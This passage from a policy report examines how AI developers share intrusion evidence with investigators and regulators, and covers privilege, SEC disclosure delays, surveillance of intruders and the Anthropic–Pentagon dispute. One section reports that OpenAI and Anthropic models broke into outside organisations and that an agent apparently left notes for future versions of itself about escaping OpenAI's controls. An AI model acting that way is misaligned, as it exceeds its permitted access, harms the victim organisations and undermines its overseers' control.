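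Privilege protects communications about facts, but not the facts themselves. The developer can therefore give the FBI its logs and the file-moving program while withholding its lawyers' analysis. This is usually the sensible compromise, though investigators would have to repeat work the security firm had already done and might miss what the engineers had noticed.

Sharing the analysis itself is risky because most American federal courts don't let a company give a privileged document to the government and still withhold it from other opponents. English courts have been more accommodating. In a 1988 case, the Court of Appeal ruled that British Coal could give privileged papers to the police for a criminal investigation without losing privilege in its civil suit.

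### Regulators and shareholders

The 2015 Act prevents regulators from using shared indicators against a company's "lawful" activities. A company with poor security may be worried because its activities were not lawful. The Act also doesn't stop a regulator from obtaining the same facts through its own demands.

After Russian intelligence hacked SolarWinds, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the company and its security chief in October 2023, accusing them of misleading investors about its defences. The complaint quoted employees' internal messages about weak security. A judge dismissed most of the claims in 2024 and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025, but security staff elsewhere had already seen that a candid message could end up in a complaint. In Britain, the NCSC's promise of confidentiality reduces this fear, but only as far as the data protection regulator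 is concerned.

Anthropic has also had to consider public investors since its shares began trading in November 2026. SEC rules require a listed company to announce a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Officials can delay the announcement in rare cases. OpenAI's argument in 2023 that no customer data was missing would not be enough to show that an incident at a listed company was immaterial, because investors could care more about stolen training methods than about customers' email addresses.

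A company can report an intrusion to the FBI in confidence, and the SEC's rules don't prevent this, so fear for the share price is a poor reason to avoid the FBI. Any announcement the rules require doesn't have to name the attacker, either. But the rules could make a company less eager to find out who the attacker was. The theft of a few design documents might seem immaterial unless the company learns that a foreign intelligence service took them, rather than a student. Companies must decide without unreasonable delay whether an intrusion is material, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company was slow to investigate or had a difficult case.

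### What happened after the companies disclosed

By the end of July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both published accounts of intrusions by their own models. On 3 August, 15 Republican state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, less than two weeks after the company's admission about Hugging Face. The Iowa Attorney General announced the letter in *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026).

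The attorneys general told OpenAI to keep its internal communications, model logs and other records of the intrusion and any similar tests. Knowles (2026), in *AG Marshall joins 15-state demand for OpenAI records*, reports that they also asked OpenAI to protect employees who reported harmful conduct, and to stop this kind of testing until it could show that it could contain the models. They wanted any notes that an agent had left for "future versions of itself" about escaping OpenAI's controls. Stan (2026), in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*, calls such letters a standard first step before litigation.

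They had not filed a lawsuit, but two states soon went further by issuing subpoenas. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced one on 24 August. California's attorney general, a Democrat, revealed another at the start of October, part of a wider inquiry into the security risks of OpenAI's models, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission planned to formally investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, perhaps starting that month. The EU's AI Act allows large fines, though some lawyers argue that its research exemption covers the companies' tests.

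These inquiries can be seen as ordinary accountability, since OpenAI holds almost all the evidence of what its staff knew. Once a company expects litigation, it must keep the relevant records, and a court can punish it for destroying them. The letter therefore makes it more likely that investigators will eventually be able to find out who was responsible inside OpenAI. A voluntary technical report can't do this by itself, because the company decides what goes into it.

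A lawyer might reasonably advise the next developer to publish only a short statement, like OpenAI's first one. The Record noted that this statement did not specify what data the agent had reached, how long it had access or which software was vulnerable. OpenAI later disclosed much more. The state attorneys general's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) suggests that OpenAI may have broken the law, based on "facts already in the public record", many of which OpenAI had published itself.

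It would have been a bad choice for OpenAI to stay completely silent, because Hugging Face had already found the name of one of OpenAI's servers. Hiding an intrusion can also be a crime. In 2022, a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstruction for concealing a 2016 breach from federal regulators who were already investigating the company.

Anthropic's case is a better test of the incentive to keep quiet. Two of the organisations its models had broken into had not noticed, and Anthropic found the incidents only by searching its own transcripts. A developer that never searches has nothing to disclose. Other developers will have less reason to search if the Commission treats Anthropic as harshly as a company that concealed an intrusion, though giving Anthropic credit for searching could encourage them to do the same. None of these inquiries has reached an outcome,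 so it is too early to know how developers will respond.

### Proposals for a safe harbour

A safe harbour protects a company from certain legal consequences if it meets set conditions. In the broadest relevant proposal, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods want the law to keep the records of an intrusion confidential whether or not a lawyer directed the investigation, so that investigators can write things down. In return, companies would have to disclose specified evidence and analysis.

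The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires certain organisations to report serious incidents to CISA. It bars opponents from using the report in court and, with limited exceptions, stops regulators from punishing the organisation based on information they obtained only through the report. Opponents and regulators can still get the same facts from other sources. Congress could similarly protect AI developers that voluntarily report to the FBI.

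Aviation offers an older example. American pilots who report an unintentional violation to a NASA-run system within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. NASA removes their names from the reports. Reports without names work well for finding recurring hazards but would work less well for attribution, because investigators usually need to return to the victim for more logs.

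A narrower reform would let companies give investigators a privileged report without losing privilege against anyone else. Congress has already done this for banks that share documents with their regulators. In the Clark Hill case, this reform would have removed one risk of giving the report to the FBI, but it would not have helped if the report was never privileged, which is possible.

The strongest objection to broad protection is that it could hide negligence. Customers who lost their data would find it harder to prove that the company had ignored warnings, and the company would have less to fear from ignoring them. Protecting only the report, while letting courts demand the original logs and messages, would meet much of this objection. Customers would still have to pay an expert to repeat the analysis, which a small group might not be able to afford.

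Some companies' lawyers have opposed the narrower reform too. A committee of the federal courts considered a general version in 2006 and 2007 but did not recommend it. Critics feared that agencies would start demanding privileged documents in every case once sharing them seemed harmless. A rule for intrusion reports would need to forbid agencies from treating a refusal to share as a lack of cooperation.

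Congress could also require companies to share evidence instead of rewarding them for it. Doc McConnell of the security firm Finite State told Alger that the American approach already contrasts with the European Union's strict reporting rules, and the Congressional Research Service lists a mandate among the options for renewing the 2015 Act. A mandate that covered stolen design details would have brought the 2023 OpenAI intrusion to the government's attention. But companies could deliberately report as little as possible, because they can meet a deadline without volunteering their best guess about the attacker.

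Neither a mandate nor an American safe harbour would bind the European Commission, so a developer with European customers would still have to consider whether a candid report to the FBI might later reach the Commission.

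## Where do a government's aims conflict with the developer's?

A developer that gives investigators everything they ask for may still disagree with them about what to do next. The developer mainly wants to stop the theft and get back to work. An agency may care more about learning who sent the intruder, even if that takes months and leaves the developer at risk.

### Watching or evicting

Suppose that in the invented case the intruder still has access on Tuesday, through another stolen account that the engineers have just found. The FBI thinks that watching the intruder for two more weeks might lead it past the Rotterdam server to group A's own machines. It can ask the developer to wait before shutting the intruder out, but it normally can't order the developer to do so.

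Waiting has worked before. In August 1986 Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who ran computers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California, looked into a 75-cent accounting error and found an intruder. The laboratory let Stoll watch him for about ten months. The intruder's calls were usually too short for phone companies to trace, so Stoll wrote fake files about missile defence to keep him reading. Engineers eventually traced the calls to Markus Hess in Hanover. Later a man in Pittsburgh wrote to the laboratory asking for the fake documents, which suggested that Hess was passing on what he found. Hess and his associates had been selling material to the KGB, and a German court convicted him in 1990.

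Watching an intruder went much worse for the US Office of Personnel Management, which held background investigations of people with security clearances. In March 2014 the Department of Homeland Security warned it of a hacker in its network, and officials watched the hacker for two months to learn more. They ended the operation on 27 May, when the hacker got too close to the background files. But on 7 May someone else had logged in with a contractor's stolen password, and nobody had noticed. That intruder stayed and took the records of 21.5 million people. Evicting the first hacker in March might not have prevented this, but watching that hacker didn't reveal the second intruder.

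How long a developer can safely wait before removing an intruder depends on what the intruder could take. Suppose the developer's model weights fill two terabytes. An intruder could copy them in about four and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to one megabit per second, the same copy takes about six months, so the weights are fairly safe while the developer watches the intruder for two weeks. But the intruder could still copy 40 gigabytes of training code in under four days, and the slow network would make a competent intruder suspicious.

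Watching an intruder mostly benefits the government and other victims, while the developer would have to explain to its customers why it let the intruder copy their data for a second week. The developer could instead steer the intruder towards decoy files, as Stoll did, and agree with the FBI on when it will stop watching without further discussion.

### Silence or disclosure

The SEC requires a listed company to announce a material intrusion within four business days, which can warn the intruder. Item 1.05(c) of Form 8-K, the form for such announcements, therefore lets the Attorney General delay the announcement.

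Under guidelines from the Department of Justice (2023), the Attorney General has to find that the announcement itself would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, however serious the intrusion was. The department expects that most companies can describe an incident generally enough to avoid that risk, so a foreign service's theft of training code would not automatically meet this test.

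| Period of delay | Maximum length | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 30 days | A substantial risk to national security or public safety |
| Additional | 30 days | The risk continues |
| Final | 60 days | Extraordinary circumstances, and a continuing risk to national security |
| Anything longer | Up to the SEC | The Attorney General considers it necessary and the SEC grants an exemption |

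A company that wants a delay contacts the FBI, directly or through another agency. It might argue that the intruder used a flaw that has no fix yet, or that the affected system holds sensitive government information. The FBI records the facts, checks its own files, consults other agencies and sends the Justice Department its evaluation. The Attorney General has to act within the same four business days, so the department advises companies to call the FBI before they finish deciding whether the incident is material. A company still waiting for an answer on the fourth day must file anyway (Skadden, 2023).

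An agency can also propose a delay, and its reasons are more likely to involve attribution. The announcement might expose a confidential source, or warn hackers whose servers the FBI is about to seize. According to the Department of Justice, the risk of exposing secrets is greater if the company learned of the intrusion only because an agency told it. The company has to agree to any delay an agency proposes, and needs the Attorney General's approval if it wants one itself.

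No official count of these delays appears to be public. *Cybersecurity* (2024), a post on a corporate law site, cites a newspaper report that companies had used the provision "several times" by June 2024. AT&T, for example, learned on 19 April 2024 that a hacker claimed to have copied its call logs, and told investors on 12 July, after a delay that the Justice Department had approved (Friedman, 2024, *AT&T discloses information to SEC on cyber incident following Justice Dept. approval*). AT&T understood that the authorities had caught at least one person by then, so the delay may have helped investigators.

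The network equipment maker F5 is a closer parallel to an AI developer, because some of its source code was stolen by intruders who F5 believed worked for a state. F5 discovered the intrusion on 9 August 2025. The Justice Department approved a delay in disclosure on 12 September, according to TipRanks' *F5 says delay in cyberattack disclosed approved by DOJ*, and F5 announced the intrusion on 15 October. Its shares fell sharply and shareholders sued. Hagens Berman (2026), a law firm that represents shareholders, said it was examining whether the announcement had come in time. The firm has an interest in finding that it hadn't, but an approved delay applies only to the SEC's deadline, and shareholders can still ask what the company knew in August.

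The three ordinary periods add up to 120 days. The United States took about that long to blame Russia for the SolarWinds intrusion, and Britain took far longer in the Electoral Commission case. A developer will therefore often have to announce an intrusion long before the government is ready to say who did it.

### Prosecution or secrecy

A criminal trial can expose an agency's sources and the developer's trade secrets. Before 1980, an American defendant could threaten to reveal classified information in court, and prosecutors had no good way to find out beforehand how much would come out. The Classified Information Procedures Act moved that argument to before the trial:

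1. Prosecutors can ask the judge, without the defence present, to let them remove or summarise classified details in the evidence they hand over.
2. The defence must give notice of any classified information it expects to reveal.
3. The judge decides, in a closed hearing if necessary, which of it the defence may use.
4. Prosecutors can offer a summary or an admission of the relevant facts instead.
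5. If the judge finds the substitute unfair, the Attorney General can still forbid disclosure. The judge then normally dismisses the charges, but can choose a lighter remedy, such as dropping one count or excluding a witness.

Suppose again that the payment record came from a spy at the hosting company. The defence says that an imitator used group A's account, and asks who copied the record and whether that person could have altered it. If the judge agrees that these questions matter, the agency has to choose between protecting its spy and continuing the trial. The developer may badly want a conviction, but it has no say in that decision.

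Prosecutors have dropped a case rather than disclose how the FBI identified a suspect online. In 2015 the FBI took control of Playpen, a hidden website for images of child abuse, and used hacking software to find out who was visiting it. Lawyers for one defendant, Jay Michaud, asked for the software's full code. The FBI refused, and the judge excluded the evidence. In March 2017 prosecutors dropped the case, telling the court that disclosure was "not currently an option", and the FBI kept its technique for use in other investigations.

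The main protection for the developer's secrets is 18 U.S.C. 1835. In a prosecution for trade secret theft or economic espionage, the judge must make the orders needed to keep the secrets confidential, and prosecutors can immediately appeal an order to disclose them. Since 2016 the judge has also had to let the owner explain, under seal, why information should stay secret. The owner doesn't lose trade secret protection by giving the information to prosecutors. But section 1835 doesn't apply if the only charge is hacking. The developer would then depend on the judge's general power to restrict access to evidence.

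Prosecutors can sometimes avoid revealing trade secrets at trial by choosing a different charge. In 1997 an FBI sting caught Kai-Lo Hsu and others trying to buy the process for making Taxol, a cancer drug. The trial judge ordered prosecutors to show the defence the documents containing the process. In 1998 an appeals court disagreed, because the charges were attempt and conspiracy, and prosecutors did not have to prove that the documents held real trade secrets. An AI developer could reasonably ask prosecutors to consider those charges. Prosecutors did try Linwei Ding for completed thefts from Google, apparently without making the secrets public, so even a trial for completed theft won't necessarily ruin a developer.

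In Britain, prosecutors can ask a judge for permission to withhold sensitive material under "public interest immunity". If withholding it would make the trial unfair, they have to disclose it or drop the case.

A developer that sues the thief may run into the same obstacle. In 2015 a federal judge in New York dismissed a Greek shipowner's defamation suit against United Against Nuclear Iran, a private campaign group, because the case would have exposed state secrets. The government wasn't a party, and it didn't tell the shipowner what the secrets were.

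### Investigator, customer and regulator

The FBI may be investigating a break-in at a developer while the Pentagon buys the developer's models and the NSA tests new ones before release. A developer in a dispute with one agency has to consider who else will see what it tells the FBI.

Anthropic has been in a dispute with the US Defense Department since late 2025 over how the department could use Claude. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the background. The department had granted Anthropic a Top Secret site clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the department demanded the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance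 of Americans.

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, then designated it a "supply chain risk" under two laws. Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts and got opposite results.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin struck down one designation on 27 August, along with the president's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Lin found that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising them in public. The government's evidence did not show how Anthropic could alter or disable a model once the military had it. In Washington, an appeals court upheld the other designation on 25 September, two to one. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority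 took seriously the prospect that an "overly constrained" model might shut down during a military operation. Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. The Pentagon can therefore still exclude Anthropic from military contracts, but the government-wide ban on its use has no effect.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Anthropic argues that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

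The Pentagon has been replacing Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the switch was nearly complete for classified work. The rest of the administration doesn't entirely share the Pentagon's view. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) described the differences between the Pentagon and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick.

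#### The rule on ending contracts

NSPM-11, the June memorandum that offers developers help with security, applies the Pentagon's position to every AI supplier. Agencies must use their contracts to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that agencies rely on, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). As far as the law permits, they must end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. They can do so "for default", which treats the company as having broken the contract, or "for convenience", which doesn't and usually means paying for work already done.

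The memorandum allows limited waivers. Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* connects these waivers with the NSA, which was using Anthropic's Mythos model. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement lawyer, told the publication that agencies would still have to implement the policy contract by contract.

A developer that loses a government contract can still report a crime to the FBI like any other victim, but in practice the government may not keep its roles as customer and investigator so separate. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz discuss the memorandum as a way to manage companies the government depends on. Nguyen, a former NSA official, describes contracts and shared threat intelligence as the incentives, and the loss of contracts as the penalty. A developer might conclude that the best warnings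 will go to companies that accept the government's terms.

#### Has the dispute harmed security cooperation?

There is no public evidence that it has. Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos before releasing it to outsiders in April, and according to the court order, the company was still in frequent contact with several agencies about how to use the model. In September the NSA, CISA and the FBI published an advisory that supported Anthropic's accusations of distillation.

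The account of frequent contact comes from Anthropic's own statement to the court. The government did not dispute the statement, but Anthropic had a reason to show that officials still trusted it. Officials who want to use a powerful model might be less eager to help its maker find an intruder. If the FBI had become slower to warn Anthropic, or Anthropic slower to call the FBI, outsiders would probably not know.

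Developers also have a reason to be careful about reporting intrusions. The law behind the designation that Lin struck down defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system. A developer that tells the FBI about a foreign intelligence service in its network gives the government evidence of such a risk. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act's limits on regulators may not cover a decision about which supplier to use.

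According to Crowell & Moring's summary, an executive order of 20 November requires federal contractors to notify the White House immediately if Congress asks about their communications or work with the executive branch, and to follow instructions to withhold anything that officials consider privileged. If a committee asked how the FBI had handled a break-in at a developer with a federal contract, the developer might have to withhold its emails with the agents.

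### When an accusation suits a policy

Governments can use an attribution to support policies they already favour, such as a trade demand or a limit on chip exports. A developer might find its evidence cited for a policy it opposes, although Anthropic favours the chip restrictions that its distillation accusations support.

A government may also stay quiet for policy reasons when a victim wants it to act. In December 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that, to protect a trade truce, the United States had halted plans to sanction China's Ministry of State Security over Salt Typhoon, a hacking campaign against telephone companies.

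American agencies point to several safeguards. ODNI's analytic standards require analysts to be objective and independent of political considerations, and analysts can complain to an ombudsman about political pressure. Prosecutors have to convince a grand jury. These safeguards apply more to the soundness of a judgement than to whether and when officials publish it, and they depend on analysts feeling safe to disagree.

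In April 2025 the National Intelligence Council judged that Venezuela's government was probably not directing Tren de Aragua, a criminal gang. This undercut President Trump's legal argument for deporting alleged members. In May the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, dismissed the council's acting head and his deputy. Gabbard's office accused them of politicising intelligence, while critics believed she was punishing them for an unwelcome conclusion. Investigators of an intrusion face much the same question, whether a state controls the hackers, and an analyst who remembers the dismissals may hesitate to give an inconvenient answer.

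Published accusations are also a poor guide to who attacks whom, because a government is unlikely to accuse an ally or a country it is negotiating with.

### Companies that answer to several governments

Suppose the invented developer also has an office in London, and the intruder has reached that office's network too. The FBI wants to keep watching the intruder in San Francisco, while the NCSC advises the London office to remove the intruder. If the London office acts first, the intruder will probably guess that staff in San Francisco also know about the intrusion.

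The governments' rules on secrecy also differ. The US Attorney General can delay a company's announcement to investors, but British law still usually gives the company 72 hours to tell the Information Commissioner's Office about a breach that puts people's personal data at risk. A confidential report to a regulator is less likely than a public filing to warn an intruder, though it increases the number of people who know.

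A legal demand from one country can also conflict with another country's law. In 2013 Microsoft refused to give American prosecutors a customer's emails because they were on a server in Dublin. The case had reached the Supreme Court when, in 2018, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires American providers to produce data they control wherever they store it. European Union law restricts the transfer of personal data to foreign authorities, so a developer with logs in Dublin may need lawyers in both countries before it can answer an American warrant.

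Chinese developers face similar conflicts. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a serious flaw in Log4j, which is widely used software, and told the American foundation that maintains it. The next month, according to Chinese media, China's industry ministry suspended a cybersecurity partnership with the business for six months because it had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry. A Chinese company that found an intruder in its network would have good reason to tell the Chinese government before telling any foreign victim.

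### Arrangements that might help

Many of these arguments would be easier to settle before an intrusion than in the middle of one. An agreement between the developer and the FBI could cover:

- who decides when to evict an intruder, and which systems the intruder must never reach;
- what evidence the developer will hand over, and how soon;
- which other agencies may see it, and whether they may use it in decisions about contracts;
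- how much notice each side gives before it makes a public statement.

Existing agreements and guidance cover parts of this. In January 2025 CISA published a playbook for sharing information about AI security incidents, after exercises with government and industry. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed, test their models, and both have signed memorandums of understanding with the British government. None of the published texts appears to specify who decides when to evict an intruder. Even an agreement that did might not hold in a serious dispute. For example, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic remove restrictions that were already part of the terms under which the Pentagon used Claude.

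Governments could also separate the people who investigate intrusions from those who regulate companies or buy from them. The clearest working example is the NCSC's promise not to pass a company's information to the data protection regulator without consent. The United States tried something similar with the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts that began work in 2022 and had no power to fine anyone. In a 2024 report on a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service, the board criticised the company in detail, though Microsoft had cooperated. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025, while they were investigating Salt Typhoon. There is no publicly known barrier of this kind between the FBI's investigators and the Pentagon's buyers.

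Another option is an outside forensic firm whose analysts hold clearances. They could compare the developer's logs with the agency's classified records, then tell the developer how far to trust the agency's conclusion without revealing the evidence. British courts use a similar arrangement in some national security cases, where a cleared lawyer called a special advocate sees secret evidence on behalf of someone who can't. Special advocates have long complained that they can hardly test the evidence because they can't ask the person they represent about it. A forensic analyst who couldn't discuss the Prague server with the developer's engineers would have the same problem.

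The firm would also depend on the government for its clearances, and perhaps for much of its income, so it might be reluctant to contradict an agency. Large security firms already employ cleared staff, and OpenAI brought in one of them, CrowdStrike, after the Hugging Face intrusion. But no AI developer appears to have said publicly that it has used a firm in this way.
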